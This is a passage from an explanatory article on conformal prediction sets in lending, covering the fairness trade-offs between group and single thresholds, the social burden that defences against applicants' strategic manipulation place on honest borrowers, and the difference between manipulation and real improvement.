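Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 participants and 30,000 answers. The groups were made up of the people shown or heard in the tasks, not the participants. For each group, the researchers calculated how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer compared with no help. The last two columns give the largest improvement divided by the smallest, so 1 means every group benefited equally.

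| Task and groups | Gap in set size, one threshold | Gap in set size, group thresholds | Ratio of benefits, one threshold | Ratio of benefits, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Group thresholds nearly equalised coverage but widened the difference in benefit in all three tasks. In the voice task, a single threshold improved the odds by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's, while group thresholds improved them by 43% for women's and 12% for men's.

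Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead, but in their own data this wasn't always enough. A third method, which fixes the average set size, produced almost equal sizes for men's and women's biographies (a gap of 0.01), yet its ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with group thresholds. Chance also affects these ratios. With 2,500 answers per method and two groups, a ratio of roughly 1.1 would be unremarkable even if the true benefits were equal.

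*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five conformal methods and four tasks, using language models in place of human participants. In every task, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes, and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. The simulation matched the human results on which method was less fair, but not on how much less fair it was. For voices, group thresholds gave one group a 79% larger benefit than the other in the simulation, compared with 28% among people. The study cannot separate the effects of equal coverage and equal set sizes, because it has only five methods per task and the two trade off against each other.

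Liu and colleagues balanced accuracy and fairness well by setting thresholds for clusters of similar labels rather than for groups of people. This is encouraging for the lender, who already has a reason to calibrate separately for "default". The strategic group thresholds of Csillag and colleagues might widen differences as ordinary group thresholds do, but nobody appears to have tested them with human decision-makers.

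A single threshold can also burden groups unequally. If 18% of all applicants get both labels, the share could be 12% in a group that makes up three quarters of applicants and 36% among the rest, even with coverage above the target in both groups. The lender should therefore report how often applicants in each group get both labels, along with the group's coverage.

### The burden on honest applicants

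Research on strategic classification, which studies single decisions instead of sets, measures how much defences against manipulation burden the people who deserve a positive decision. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost such people must bear to be accepted.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true probability of repaying is at least 0.50, and making that probability look 0.10 higher costs an applicant as much as the loan is worth. If the lender sets the cut-off at 0.60, only people at 0.50 or above can afford to reach it. The lender then accepts exactly the people it wants, but everyone between 0.50 and 0.60 has to manipulate their features to get in. Someone at 0.55 spends half the value of the loan doing so.

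Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict always arises when larger apparent improvements are harder to achieve. Any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores manipulation also imposes a higher social burden. They suggest choosing a cut-off between the two extremes, based on how much the burden matters.

The result also holds for prediction sets if the lender refuses everyone whose set contains both labels. Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.65 then makes the cut-off stricter, lowering the highest acceptable default probability from 0.45 to 0.35. If the lender instead reviews these applicants fairly by hand, they can still get the loan without changing anything, so the burden is mostly time and paperwork.

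The burden also differs between groups. In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A stricter cut-off therefore widens the difference in burden even if raising a score costs everyone the same. If one group faces twice the cost, its members bear twice the burden of people in the other group with the same scores. Milli and colleagues assumed these costs rather than measuring them.

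*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines a decision-maker who must use one rule for two groups, one of which can manipulate its features more easily than the other. The best rule can make only two kinds of error, accepting unqualified people from the group that manipulates more easily and rejecting qualified people from the other group.

Prediction sets can have a similar effect. Two borrowers may each have a true default probability of 0.40, but only one can afford to make it look like 0.30. At the strategic threshold, that borrower's set contains only "repays", while the other's contains both labels. If both borrowers repay, both sets contain the true label, so the difference does not show up in coverage.

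Subsidizing manipulation by the disadvantaged group may not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues construct a case in which the decision-maker pays 44% of that group's costs and, because its members can now reach higher scores, raises the cut-off from 0.398 to 0.546. Qualified members with true scores between 0.300 and 0.348 are no longer accepted. A member with a true score of 0.35 is still accepted, but spends 99% of what acceptance is worth, up from 47%. The other group is also worse off, and only the decision-maker gains. Such cases may not be common, and a decision-maker can avoid them by keeping its decisions the same when it introduces the subsidy.

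### Who still has a reason to manipulate

A higher threshold makes manipulation pointless for some applicants, such as defaulters 7 and 8 in the example with nine applicants, but it can give others a new reason to manipulate. Applicant 6 will repay and has a predicted default probability of 0.45. With ordinary calibration, an honest application produces "repay" alone. With strategic calibration, it produces both labels, and applicant 6 can remove "default" only by using the trick, which lowers the probability to 0.25. If both labels mean refusal, applicant 6 has a reason to manipulate under strategic calibration that did not exist under ordinary calibration.

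Whether manipulation falls overall depends on how many people are near the new cut-off. If each of the 1,000 applicants could lower their default probability by 0.20, 100 people could turn a refusal into an approval at the ordinary threshold, and 140 could at the strategic one. In a numerical example in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), the decision-maker reduced manipulation by giving more weight to admitting qualified people. This also made the outcome fairer and left the decision-maker only slightly worse off.

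When the defence discourages people from altering their features, they alter them less than it assumes, and coverage ends up above the target. The lender cannot simply lower the threshold to remove the excess, because altering features would then work again. Part of the extra set size is therefore needed to deter people from doing so.

Another option is to drop features that are easy to manipulate, which removes the reason to alter them. The model then loses any genuine information they carried, and less accurate predictions also widen the sets. Kaur and colleagues show that, in linear regression, whether dropping features makes predictions better or worse depends on how hard each feature is to manipulate.

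### Manipulation and real improvement

The coverage guarantee for strategic manipulation does not apply when people really improve, because improvement changes the label as well as the features. Coverage may still hold, since the prediction and the outcome have moved in the same direction.

Coverage is at greater risk when an improvement doesn't show in the features. Suppose 80% of the people whose prediction set contains only "defaults" do default, and a debt-advice service halves that share without changing any feature the model uses. Coverage among them falls to 40%. No list of feature alterations protects against this, because their features have not changed.

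Treating improvement as manipulation also weakens the reward for improving. A borrower whose true default probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40 would move from "defaults" to "repays" at the ordinary threshold, but at the strategic threshold the borrower's prediction set contains both labels before and after the change. Milli and colleagues note that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the rule encourages others to improve, so a defence that blocks improvement along with manipulation loses this justification.

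The lender can leave real improvements out of the set of alterations only if it can distinguish them from manipulation. An applicant's debt ratio may fall because they repaid a loan or because they moved it into a relative's name, and the model receives the same number either way. The lender needs documents or a reviewer to find out which happened. Even then, as Hu and colleagues point out, unequal access remains a problem because not everyone has the means to improve.
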